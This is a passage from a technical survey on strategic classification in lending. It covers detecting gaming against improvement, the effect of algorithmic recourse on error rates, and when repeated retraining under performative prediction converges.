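For the next check, the lender compares repayment rates among borrowers with the same predicted chance of repaying, say 80%. If 80% of those whose features stayed the same repay, but only 60% of those who recently changed their features do, the old relationship between features and repayment no longer holds for everyone.

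König and colleagues prove that, among positions the old model accepts, the best model stays the same after a refit if and only if knowing whether a person acted on advice adds nothing to a prediction from their current features. At 0.5 in the score example, that knowledge supplies all the predictive information in the gaming version but adds none in the improvement version.

A shortfall among movers can occur without gaming. König and colleagues give an example in which a company rejects only engineers who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. This combination reveals low autonomy, a trait the company can't observe. The rejected engineers then earn degrees and look like other degree holders. But by the example's equations, only 18% of these newcomers are qualified, compared with 55% of the original degree holders. None of the newcomers was qualified before, so the degree did help,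 but they started from a lower level.

The gap between movers and non-movers therefore predicts how a refit will affect people at that position. Whether the movers improved shows up in the change in their outcomes, which the lender can rarely observe because it has no repayment records for people it rejected.

Identifying movers requires a history of each person's features. A lender without one can compare reapplicants it rejected earlier with first-time applicants who have the same score. If it approves both groups in the same month, a recession affects both. The comparison tends to understate gaming, since some first-time applicants will have learned about the threshold from others. In the gaming version with 100 applicants, there are 20 movers between 0.5 and 0.55, none of whom will repay, and 5 non-movers, all of whom will. If half the movers are first-time applicants, 5 of the 15 first-time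 applicants repay, or 33%, and none of the 10 reapplicants do. The gap between first-time applicants and reapplicants is then 33 percentage points, while the gap between non-movers and movers is 100. Reapplicants may also differ in other ways, such as needing the money more urgently.

### A group with no reason to respond

People who do not face the classifier, or gain nothing from it, show what would have happened without a response. Camacho and Conover calculated the same poverty score from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, where a low score brought no benefit. Those distributions were smooth at 47, so changes in the economy could not explain the jump.

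Such a comparison is hard when the groups differ, as they do in American health insurance. Medicare, the public programme for older people, pays private plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses. In the traditional programme, Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they have less reason to record every diagnosis. According to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, members of private plans had risk scores about 14% higher in 2024 than similar people in the traditional programme. The commission projects a gap of about 10% for 2026, after the government finished phasing in a new risk model meant to reduce the effect of these recording differences.

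MedPAC separately estimates how much of the extra payment arises because people whose scores overstate their costs are more likely to join private plans. A lender has to make the same distinction, since customers who would have been different anyway can look like customers who responded to the classifier. MedPAC says that even with this estimate, the available data are often not enough to distinguish more thorough documentation from fraud.

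The size of the gap is also in dispute. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from an industry group, cites a government analysis that puts the effect of more intensive recording at only 1.5–2%. The industry group has an interest in a low figure, but the disagreement suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how one makes the two populations comparable.

### Ranking the likely gamers

When the same organisations submit many cases, the operator can compare them with one another. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, developed a method for this, with insurers that report diagnoses as the main example. In their model, each insurer chooses the reporting rate d that maximises

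R(d) − λ c(d − d*)

Here R is the payout, d* is the true rate of the illness among the insurer's members, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game. The operator sees the reported rate d but not d*, so it can't calculate λ, because a high reported rate may come from gaming or from sick members. For one choice of R and c, an insurer with λ = 10 and a true rate of 5% reports 10%, while a more honest one with λ = 30 and a true rate of 12% reports about 14%. An auditor who went by reported rates would investigate the more honest insurer.

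Chang and colleagues prove that the operator can still rank insurers by comparing what each would have reported for the *same* members. Each insurer is then analogous to a medical treatment, so standard methods for estimating treatment effects apply. The ranking is correct if the data include every characteristic that affects both a person's choice of insurer and their diagnosis, if every kind of person could be with any insurer, and if all insurers face the same rewards and basic costs. The method also counts every remaining difference between insurers as gaming, even when the difference arises because some doctors diagnose more carefully.

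In simulated data with 20 insurers whose members differed strongly, seven audits guided by the best version of the method caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for outliers. When the insurers' members were alike, the advantage disappeared.

The test on real data gave weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues used the records of 37,893 people in Medicare, treated each US state as one organisation, and ranked states by how often doctors diagnosed diabetes in comparable patients. They compared this ranking with 104 statistics about state health care. The strongest positive correlations were with the share of for-profit providers among outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology services (0.294, p = 0.036) and the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals (0.272, p = 0.053). Both fit the suspicion that profit encourages exaggeration, but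 among 104 comparisons one would expect about five with p below 0.05 by chance. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and recommend running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results at first.

For a lender, the method suits brokers or branches that each submit hundreds of applications. An individual applicant provides far too little data.

### Response or recession

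A recession and a response to the model can both move the features and raise defaults. They tend to differ in these respects:

- *Timing.* A response follows the release of a rule, or of advice about it, as in Colombia. A recession has its own dates.
- *Place.* A response to a threshold affects people who can reach it. A recession usually affects the whole range of scores, though often not equally.
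- *Features.* People change what the model rewards. If the lender removes a feature from the model and the feature drifts back, that points to a response.
- *People.* A recession also reaches people who never deal with the lender.

None of these is decisive alone, since a recession may hit people near the threshold hardest and may begin in the month of a new release. The lender can get firmer evidence by deliberately varying its decisions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard, which divides a feature into ranges, gives everyone in a range the same decision regardless of merit, and swaps the decisions at fixed intervals. If the number of people in a range repeatedly changes with the decision, the decisions are causing the drift, because a recession would not follow the swaps.

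In simulations, the test raised a false alarm in 0–20% of runs where people did not respond to the classifier, and it mostly still worked when the data also drifted for other reasons. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with a known response to test it on. The test also requires the operator to knowingly make wrong decisions, which a lender could justify for very few applicants, if any.

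They also tried two ordinary drift detectors. The one that monitors the features often detected the response but can't distinguish it from other drift. The one that monitors for rising error never detected it, because in these simulations the response made the classifier's predictions more accurate. Once people have fully adjusted to a model, the data stop shifting, so a lender that compares this month only with last month may see nothing unusual even though a fifth of its applicants are exactly at the threshold. The lender should therefore keep a reference sample from before the model's release.

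## What recourse does to the error rate before any refit

A lender that gives recourse is itself causing the distribution shift, so it can work out much of the effect on its errors before anyone responds. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) compared a fixed classifier's error rate with and without recourse. They call recourse harmful if it raises the error rate, and they find that it often does, even when the people who follow the advice become more likely to repay.

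### Compliant and defiant responses

In their model, a rejected person with features x₀ learns of the cheapest accepted position x, and either moves exactly there or stays put. The move could affect the person's chance of a good outcome in any way, so Fokkema and colleagues study two extremes:

- In the *compliant case*, the chance becomes that of the new features, P(good | x).
- In the *defiant case*, the chance stays at that of the old features, P(good | x₀).

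Suppose 20% of applicants who owe $3,250 repay, and 50% of those who owe $1,000 do. An applicant who cuts their debt from $3,250 to $1,000 then has a 50% chance of repaying in the compliant case and 20% in the defiant case.

The compliant case is pure covariate shift. The defiant case usually adds conditional shift. Defiance resembles gaming, but Fokkema and colleagues avoid that word because people can follow advice in good faith and still be no more likely to repay. Many real responses fall between the two cases, as with the engineers whose new degrees helped them only partly. For a mixture of the two extremes, the change in the error is the weighted average of the changes in each.

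### Why the error rises in both cases

The main theorem concerns an optimal classifier, which accepts people exactly when their chance of a good outcome is at least 50%. At the *decision boundary*, where rejection turns into acceptance, the theorem assumes that this chance is exactly 50%. Take a rejected applicant whose chance of repaying is p, which is below one half:

1. Without recourse, the lender's decision is wrong if the applicant would have repaid, which has probability p.
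2. With recourse, the applicant moves just far enough to reach the boundary and gets the loan.
3. In the compliant case, the applicant now defaults with probability ½. The chance of an error has risen by ½ − p.
4. In the defiant case, the applicant defaults with probability 1 − p. The chance of an error has risen by 1 − 2p.

Averaging over everyone who follows the advice gives the theorem. The error rises in both cases, by exactly twice as much in the defiant case. If 100 rejected applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, the lender makes 10 errors on them without recourse, 50 in the compliant case and 90 in the defiant case. The advice moves these applicants from where the lender was fairly sure about them to where it is least sure.

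Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two equally large groups. The features of qualified people follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the point (1, 1), and those of unqualified people follow one of the same shape around (−1, −1). The optimal boundary is a straight line midway between the two centres, which rejects half of all applicants. If all of them follow the advice, the results per 1,000 applicants are:

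| | No recourse | Compliant | Defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 438 | 688 | 500 |
| Loans in default | 62 | 312 | 500 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate | 12.4% | 31.2% | 50% |

In the compliant case, 250 of the 500 followers default, as well as the 62 borrowers who would have defaulted anyway. In the defiant case, the lender accepts everyone, half of whom are unqualified.

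The theorem depends on the 50% chance at the boundary, which the score example lacks. In that example the score fully determines the outcome, so recourse causes no errors in the improvement version. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows that improvement can even remove errors in such a setting. Suppose the lender mistakenly sets the threshold at 0.6. If nobody responds, it wrongly rejects the 10% of applicants between 0.5 and 0.6. If applicants can improve, these people rise to 0.6 and get their loans, and the error falls to zero. This error measure doesn't include the applicants' effort or the lost opportunity of people between 0.3 and 0.4, who would have improved to reach 0.5 but can't reach 0.6. Real credit scores leave much of the outcome undetermined, so most lenders are closer to the Gaussian example.

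### What the experiments found

Fokkema and colleagues tested ten classifiers on three artificial datasets and three real ones, repeating each experiment ten times. All the experiments assume the compliant case, and in the main ones every rejected person follows the advice. For the artificial data, the researchers knew the true chance of a good outcome at every position and could draw new outcomes from it. For the real data, they trained a second model on separate records and treated its estimates as the truth. No real person followed any advice, so the results on real data also depend on simulated outcomes.

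The table shows the error before and after recourse for four of the classifiers. The results for the real datasets (census records, home equity credit lines and consumer credit) use the advice method of Wachter and colleagues.

| Data | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees | Naive Bayes | Largest neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 13% → 32% | 7% → 25% | 13% → 33% | 3% → 26% |
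| Gaussians | 14% → 35% | 14% → 35% | 16% → 29% | 13% → 39% |
| Circles | 52% → 36% | 18% → 27% | 16% → 16% | 17% → 19% |
| Census | 21% → 30% | 15% → 5% | 18% → 76% | 16% → 38% |
| Home equity | 27% → 40% | 19% → 21% | 29% → 45% | 27% → 44% |
| Consumer credit | 17% → 5% | 7% → 7% | 18% → 6% | 6% → 6% |

The error rose for all ten classifiers on the Moons and Gaussians data, and for most of them on the census and home equity data. When each rejected person followed the advice with the same probability, the rise was proportional to that probability. In the compliant Gaussian example, if one in ten rejected applicants followed a lender's advice, the lender's error would therefore rise from 12.4% to about 14.3%.

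A second theorem, for imperfect classifiers, helps to explain the exceptions. In the compliant case, the error cannot fall if at least a share ½ + ε of the followers would have had a bad outcome without recourse, where ε is how far the true chances at the recommended positions are from 50%. This guarantee therefore requires the classifier to be right about most of the people it rejects and its boundary to be in roughly the right place.

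Logistic regression fails this condition on the Circles data, where the qualified people form an inner circle and the unqualified an outer one. Its decision boundary is a straight line, which cuts through both circles. People from the outer circle who follow the advice move to that line, and many of them land inside the inner circle, where most outcomes are good.

In the consumer credit data, 93% of people have a good outcome, so a lender that accepted everyone would be wrong about 7% of the time. Logistic regression, trained to give both outcomes equal weight, was wrong 17% of the time because it rejected many people who would have repaid. Recourse got these people accepted, but approving every applicant would have done the same. The fall in error for naive Bayes is much less certain, since its error before recourse varied widely between runs.

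The results for the trees on the census data are harder to explain. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that the classifiers in such cases may do little better than guessing on the people they reject. But 76% of people in the data have a bad outcome and the trees were wrong only 15% of the time, which implies that at least 83% of the people they rejected had a bad outcome. The explanation more likely lies at the decision boundary. With everyone accepted, an error of 5% means that 95% of outcomes were good, so the chance of a good outcome at the recommended positions must have been far above 50%. The theorem assumes a score that changes continuously, but the score of a tree-based model jumps. Advice may also send people to unusual combinations of features, where the second model's estimates are least reliable.

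Fokkema and colleagues also consider cross-entropy, an error measure that many classifiers minimise in training and that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A prediction of exactly 50% has a cross-entropy of about 0.69 whether the outcome is good or bad, so recourse changes this measure by the same amount in the compliant and defiant cases. A lender that monitors only cross-entropy therefore can't tell whether its advice has helped anyone repay.

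### Why a refit does not cure the compliant case

Compliant recourse shifts the features and raises the error, which are the two usual reasons to refit. But an ideal refit, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, would return the same classifier, because the optimal classifier depends only on the chance of a good outcome at each position, and compliant recourse does not change that chance. In the Gaussian example, the error would stay at 31.2%. Fokkema and colleagues do not study refits, but this conclusion follows directly from their definitions. Jabbari uses similar reasoning for lenders with a fixed number of loans. He assumes that recourse does not change the relationship between features and qualification, so his lender keeps its scoring model and recalculates only the threshold.

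In practice, a refit may still change the classifier. A model too simple to fit the data everywhere will fit the crowded boundary more closely and other regions less well. With limited data, slightly more or slightly less than half of the people at the boundary may repay by chance, which can also shift the boundary. Either decision about these people is wrong half the time, so moving the boundary slightly doesn't reduce the error rate.

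In the defiant case, refitting does reduce the error on the recorded data. Only 12.4% of the people at the boundary in the Gaussian example repay, so the refitted model rejects them. The error then returns to about 12.4%, but the rejected applicants can ask for new advice.

### Moving the boundary to offset recourse

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also set a stricter boundary from the start. In the gaming version of the score example, a lender that sets the threshold at 0.7 accepts the same people as it would at 0.5 if nobody responded. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 raise their scores to 0.7, while those below 0.5 can't reach it.

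Fokkema and colleagues prove that in the defiant case this is the best the lender can do. If such an offset is always available, the lowest error the lender can achieve is the same with recourse as without it. Recourse then only adds effort for applicants. In the score example, a fifth of all applicants work to get loans they would have received anyway. An applicant at 0.5 spends 0.2 on raising their score, and acceptance is worth only 0.2 to them. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) defines *social burden*, a measure of this effort, as the least that a qualified person must spend to be classified correctly. It also shows that the most accurate classifier can leave applicants arbitrarily badly off.

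In the compliant case, the same offset can reduce the error, because the people who have to move become likelier to repay. Suppose that in the Gaussian example only people within a distance of 1 from the boundary follow the advice. The lender can leave the boundary where it is or shift it by 1 in the stricter direction. The results per 1,000 applicants are:

| | No recourse | Recourse, same boundary | Recourse, stricter boundary |
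|---|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 500 | 672 | 500 |
| Loans in default | 62 | 148 | 35 |
| Error rate | 12.4% | 16.0% | 9.7% |

With the stricter boundary, the lender grants loans to the same 500 people as before, but 172 of them must first improve. Their chance of repaying rises to 87%, so 23 of them default instead of 50. The lender gains, but no additional applicant gets a loan, whereas 172 more people get one with the unchanged boundary. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), an economic model of the same choice, also finds that a lender's best policy can require some previously accepted applicants to complete recourse, which leaves them worse off.

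These results hold only if the offset reproduces the original decisions exactly. A single shift in the threshold does this only if everyone can raise their score by the same amount. If some applicants can raise their scores by 0.1 and others by 0.3, a threshold of 0.7 excludes some qualified people in the first group and, in the gaming version, admits some unqualified people in the second.

### Error, profit and the applicants' welfare

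Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" and therefore unsuitable for broad adoption. They base this on the error rate, which counts correctly rejecting an applicant as much as making a loan that the borrower repays. But a lender earns nothing from a rejection, and the applicant gets no loan. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) instead give the operator one point for each repaid loan and subtract one for each default.

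By that measure, the lender in the Gaussian example scores 438 − 62 = 376 without recourse and 688 − 312 = 376 in the compliant case, so it is equally well off. Errors and the number of qualified people both rise by 188. These increases are always equal for an optimal classifier in the compliant case, because a follower's chance of repaying rises from p to ½ and the chance of an error rises by the same ½ − p. The increase in errors that is counted as harm in the theorem is therefore matched by an equal improvement in repayment. In the defiant case, the lender's score falls from 376 to 0 and nobody becomes more likely to repay, so the harm is real.

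Most lenders lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, so their boundary is above a 50% chance of repayment. If a default costs nine times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at 90%. A compliant follower who moves from 70% to 90% then brings the lender no expected profit or loss, but the chance of a wrong decision about that person falls from 70% to 10%.

Applicants can still be hurt in the compliant case. Of the 500 followers in the Gaussian example, 250 default. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) estimates that even a milder, "soft" default lowers a borrower's credit score by about 80 points at first and by about 20 points five or six years later. Whether the followers gain on average depends on what a loan is worth to them, how much a default hurts them and how much effort the change took, none of which the error rate measures. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge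 that their conclusions might differ if applicants and the operator had different losses, and add that counting effort would make recourse look worse.

In the model of Chen and colleagues, people who receive recourse sometimes share it, and others then falsely report the recommended features. The operator therefore often does best by withholding recourse from most or all rejected applicants, but this raises the average effort needed to get accepted and pushes more people towards misreporting. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes a simulation in which recourse leads to relatively good results for both institutions and applicants, but it assumes that the institutions offering recourse can also detect most cheating.

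Requiring that recourse be beneficial almost everywhere is reasonable for a rule that would bind all lenders. An individual lender can instead track the people who took its advice and see how many repay.

### Advice that aims beyond the boundary

The lender can also choose how far past the approval threshold its recourse moves people. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) proposes recommending the easiest change that reaches a chosen confidence, such as 80%, instead of one just large enough for approval. If the model's confidence is accurate and people comply, a follower who reaches a target chance τ of repaying defaults with probability 1 − τ. The chance of an error for that person falls if 1 − τ is less than p, their original chance of repaying.

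In the Gaussian example, rejected applicants have an average p of 12.4%. If all of them follow the advice, the error falls only if the target exceeds 87.6%. A target of 95% would reduce the error from 12.4% to 8.7%. A target of 80% would raise it to 16.2%, but the lender's score of repaid loans minus defaults would still rise from 376 to 676. Higher targets demand more effort, so fewer people can reach them.

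Fokkema and colleagues considered some newer methods that recommend positions further inside the accepted region. These methods look for realistic combinations of features and ignore the chance of a good outcome, so if they avoid raising the error, they do so by luck. Setting a target for that chance solves this problem, but only in the compliant case. In the defiant case, people who follow the advice in the Gaussian example repay 12.4% of the time however far they move. The recommended changes therefore also have to affect the outcome, as they do in the method proposed in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022).

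## When repeated retraining settles, where it settles, and how often to do it

A lender that refits its model gives applicants a new rule to respond to, and their response may give the lender a reason to refit again. We assume for now that the lender learns the true outcome of every applicant, including those it rejects. Even then, the refits may never end, or may end at a poor model.

### Five refits of the score example

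In the gaming version, the lender starts with a threshold of 0.50. After applicants respond, it tries thresholds in steps of 0.02 and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the recorded scores and outcomes, keeping the current threshold if there is a tie.

At 0.50, the lender wrongly accepts the 20% of applicants who raised their scores to the threshold. A threshold of 0.52 would reject all of them, and on these records its only errors would be the 2% of applicants between 0.50 and 0.52, who are qualified. But once the lender adopts it, applicants aim for 0.52. Everyone who starts between 0.32 and 0.52 gets there, including unqualified people who make up 18% of all applicants. The later refits go the same way:

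| Refit | Threshold | Error the lender expects | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 6% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 8% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 10% | 10% |

At 0.60, half of the people who moved to the threshold are qualified, and the lender's error is 10%. The lender stays there because a threshold of 0.62 would produce an error of 12% on the new records. A threshold of 0.70 would produce no error, but a refit would leave any threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 unchanged. Starting from 0.50, the lender stops at the first of these, which has the highest error. Steps of 0.01 would double the number of refits and end at the same threshold.

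Even this stopping point depends on how the lender breaks ties between thresholds. With the threshold at 0.60, nobody has a recorded score between 0.40 and 0.60, so any threshold in that gap makes the same errors on the records. Decision-tree software commonly puts a cut halfway between neighbouring values, which here means 0.50. With that cut, the error would return to 20% once people responded, and the threshold would start climbing again.

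### Stable and optimal models

The general theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts, and strategic classification is a special case. Write θ for the parameters of a model, such as its weights, and D(θ) for the distribution that the model induces. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a person z, who has features and an outcome, and let E stand for the average. The two kinds of model introduced earlier then have these exact definitions:

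- θₛ is performatively stable if θ = θₛ minimises E ℓ(z; θ) with z drawn from D(θₛ).
- θₒ is performatively optimal if θ = θₒ minimises E ℓ(z; θ) with z drawn from D(θ).

The data stay fixed in the first definition and change with the model in the second. The score example has many stable thresholds, but only 0.70 is optimal.

The two can differ even when refits settle quickly. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Their biased-coin formulas fit this case. Suppose that, at equal interest rates, 70% of one group and 30% of another would repay. For every 10 percentage points by which a prediction departs from 50%, the repayment rate moves 1 point in the same direction. A first model predicts 70% and 30%, and the repayment rates become 72% and 28%. Further refits settle at 72.2% and 27.8%, where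 predictions and outcomes agree.

The optimal model predicts 75% and 25%, although the actual rates are then 72.5% and 27.5%. It is slightly wrong about both groups, but it pushes their outcomes further apart, which makes them easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000. "Optimal" refers only to the lender's loss, which falls here because more people in the weaker group default.

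### The condition for convergence

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues says that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the average person's record moves by at most ε.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. With a large γ, a small change in the data cannot shift the minimum far.
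- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. If a record or a parameter moves by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.

The proof compares what happens after the lender deploys two different models:

1. If their parameters are a distance r apart, the data they induce are at most εr apart.
2. At any given parameter value, the slopes of the two average losses therefore differ by at most βεr.
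3. At the minimum of the first average loss, its slope is zero, so the slope of the second is at most βεr.
4. The slope of the second changes by at least γ for each unit of distance from its own minimum. The two minimums are therefore at most (εβ/γ)r apart.

A refit thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below one, repeated refitting leads to the same stable model from any starting point. Removing 99% of the initial distance to that model takes seven refits with a factor of 0.5 and 44 with a factor of 0.9.

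Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for everyone, with loss ½(y − θ)², so γ and β are both 1. Each refit sets θ to the average outcome, and people respond so that this average becomes 1 + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, refits with ε = 0.5 give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1.5, they give 1, 2.5, 4.75 and grow without limit.

Refits can also alternate forever. Suppose an epidemic forecast lies between 0 and 1. If it is at least ½, it prompts measures that stop the outbreak (outcome 0). If it is lower, the outbreak happens (outcome 1). Refitting to the latest outcome then gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each with a squared error of 1, while a constant forecast of ½ would have a squared error of ¼. The theorem does not apply because the response jumps at ½, so no finite ε describes it.

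Perdomo and colleagues prove that refits can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions (low enough sensitivity, strong convexity and smoothness) is missing. This is a worst-case result, and many refits settle even when a condition is missing. The convergence guarantee doesn't cover the score example, because a count of errors is neither smooth nor strongly convex in the threshold.

A second theorem limits how far apart stable and optimal models can be:

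distance between θₛ and θₒ ≤ 2Lε / γ

Here L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes as a person's record changes. The bound keeps the distance small when people respond weakly, but may allow a large distance when they respond strongly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable models can be far from optimal in the loss the operator actually incurs.

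An operator can increase γ by adding a penalty on large weights, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. But a strong enough penalty shrinks all weights towards zero, leaving applicants with little to respond to and the lender with little to predict from. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the penalty may remove the meaningful stable models.

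### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on a public credit dataset of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features (their use of available credit, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans). They moved these features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the model's weights on them, to lower their predicted risk of default. The changes didn't affect whether they actually defaulted, so all of them were gaming. The lender refitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

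The model settled within a few refits for small values of ε and never settled for large ones. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met the theorem's condition, so refits also settled at some values the theorem doesn't cover. The simulation supports the general pattern that weak responses are harmless and strong ones are not, but a lender can't use it to determine whether its own applicants' responses are weak enough. The formula also moves every applicant by the same amount, however far they are from being accepted, and real applicants responding to a threshold have no reason to move that way.

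### Refinements since 2020

A lender that adjusts its weights a little at a time, as in gradient descent, faces the same limit as one that refits completely. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that gradient descent converges if ε < γ/β, and can fail at or above that value for any choice of step size.

More sophisticated methods don't remove the limit either. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Computer scientists know no efficient method for that problem. The result holds even when the loss is squared and the response is linear in the model's parameters. It applies to the hardest cases, so a particular lender's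 problem may still be easy.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The operator repeatedly refits on all the data so far, then chooses at random among all the models it has produced. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture induces. They prove that the mixture becomes stable however people respond, even if a small change in the model abruptly changes the response. For strongly convex losses, the guaranteed gap between the mixture's average loss and that of the best single model on the same data shrinks roughly as (log T + 1)/T after T rounds, so going from 10 to 100 rounds cuts it about sixfold.

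In the epidemic example, refitting on all past outcomes gives forecasts of 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, which converge to the optimal forecast of ½. In general, however, a stable mixture need not have a low error. A lender that used one would also pick one of its past models at random for each applicant, so two identical people could get different decisions. The guarantee also requires a learning method that does nearly as well, on any sequence of data, as the best fixed model in hindsight. Refitting a threshold to minimise the number of errors does not generally meet that requirement.

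Old data can help a single model too. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) identifies cases where repeated retraining converges better when it uses data from earlier distributions as well as the latest one. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's simulations, keeping the old data helped slightly on one dataset and hurt on the other.

So far, only the model has caused the data to change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that also shift for outside reasons. If a share α of the distribution does not depend on the model, the condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). When α is one half, refits can tolerate twice the sensitivity. But outside events also change the stable model, so a lender in a recession may keep refitting towards a stable model that has changed by the time the lender reaches it.

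### When some people never respond

In the score example, the refits stop at 0.60 only because everyone in reach of the threshold responds. Suppose that 1% of people never change their scores. With the threshold at 0.60, the lender wrongly rejects the non-responders between 0.50 and 0.60, who are 0.1% of all applicants. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would accept them without adding any errors on the recorded data. The refit therefore sets the threshold to 0.50 without a tie-break, and the error rises back to almost 20%.

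Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove a general version. They assume that each person has a single score and that the chance of being qualified rises steadily with it. A stable threshold exists if everyone responds perfectly or if nobody responds. If some people respond perfectly and the rest never respond, there is no stable threshold, and repeated retraining makes the threshold swing between the best one for people who don't respond and a higher one. The swings get smaller as the share of people who don't respond grows.

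They treat this as a reason to doubt the model of perfect response. Real scores also often lack the pile-up that this model predicts at the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly required 620 for their best rates, and to Yelp restaurant ratings, which the site rounds to the nearest half star. Neither distribution shows a clear jump at the cutoffs. Scores on New York's high school exams did show jumps, but teachers caused them by nudging grades over the pass mark, and the jumps disappeared after a grading reform. Officials also appear to have caused the jump in Colombia's poverty scores. Sharp responses seem most plausible when insiders know the rule and control the scores.

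Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative in which each person responds to a slightly wrong idea of the threshold, so some overshoot and others fall short. The combined response is then smooth, and some threshold is at least *locally* stable, meaning that no small adjustment looks worthwhile on the data that threshold induces. This remains true when some people never respond. Refitting may still not find that threshold, but the endless cycle in the score example is less likely for a lender whose applicants know the rule only roughly.

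### Refitting while giving recourse

Avasarala and colleagues apply the theory to a lender that advises applicants and refits on the results. Their model predicts a numerical score with weights w, and recommends the change a that brings the largest rise in the score after subtracting the cost. With a quadratic cost, this gives

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

C holds the costs of changing each feature, and G describes how a change in one feature spreads to the others through the causal diagram. The number κ sets the strength of the intervention, so doubling it doubles every recommended change. The true outcome also changes, in proportion to a, so the model can represent both gaming and improvement.

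Avasarala and colleagues show that refits converge, given enough data in each round, if

κ < γ / (βΛ)

Λ is larger when features are easy to change and when changing them strongly affects other features or the outcome. Recourse that works well can therefore make refitting less stable, even if all of the change is real improvement.

They tested this on artificial data from a seven-feature loan model and on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed into six features. On the loan data, full refits converged quickly when the intervention strength κ was small but failed to converge at κ = 5, 10 and 15. On the Taiwan data, they converged within a few rounds at every κ tested. The theoretical guarantee relies on a worst-case value of β, so it covers only κ below about 10⁻⁸ on both datasets. This is so far below the values at which refits failed that the guarantee is of no practical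 use for choosing κ.

Gradient descent did better on the loan data. The weights changed less and less, although not every run reached the stopping point. Small steps help when full refits overshoot. In the one-number example, a response of 1 − 1.5θ makes refits swing ever more widely around 0.4, but moving only a quarter of the way to the refit value each time leads to 0.4. Small steps don't help with a response of 1 + 1.5θ, because each model's effect on the response moves the next model further in the same direction.

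The failures may be due more to the model than to recourse. The formula for a doesn't depend on the individual, so every applicant makes the same change and every outcome shifts by the same amount. Avasarala and colleagues use a linear model with no constant term. If it had one, and the penalty on large weights didn't apply to it, a refit could absorb the whole shift by adjusting the constant and leave the other weights unchanged. Real recourse differs from person to person, so a constant would not absorb the shift, but the experiments don't show how refits would behave in that case.

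The experiments compare a stable model and a nearly optimal one with a naive model trained as if nobody would respond. Both did better than the naive model, by a margin that grew with κ, and the stable model was close to the nearly optimal one. Applicants respond through the same causal diagram in every case, and another set of experiments, which varied the costs of changing features, also kept the diagram fixed. The results support taking the response into account, but they don't directly test the abstract's contrast between recourse that ignores causal structure and causal recourse that reduces the impact of gaming, or measure how much causal knowledge reduces gaming. The responses were also simulated, and for the Taiwan data the researchers replaced the recorded defaults with probabilities from a fitted model.

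### Refitting faster or slower than people adapt

The theory so far assumes that people have fully adapted before each refit. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and finds that the relative speed of the two sides can reverse who leads and who follows. If a spam filter stays in place for months, its operator leads, as in the original game. If the operator retrains every few hours and spammers adapt weekly, the spammers lead, because the current filter hardly matters to them and they do best by choosing messages that lead to a favourable *next* filter.

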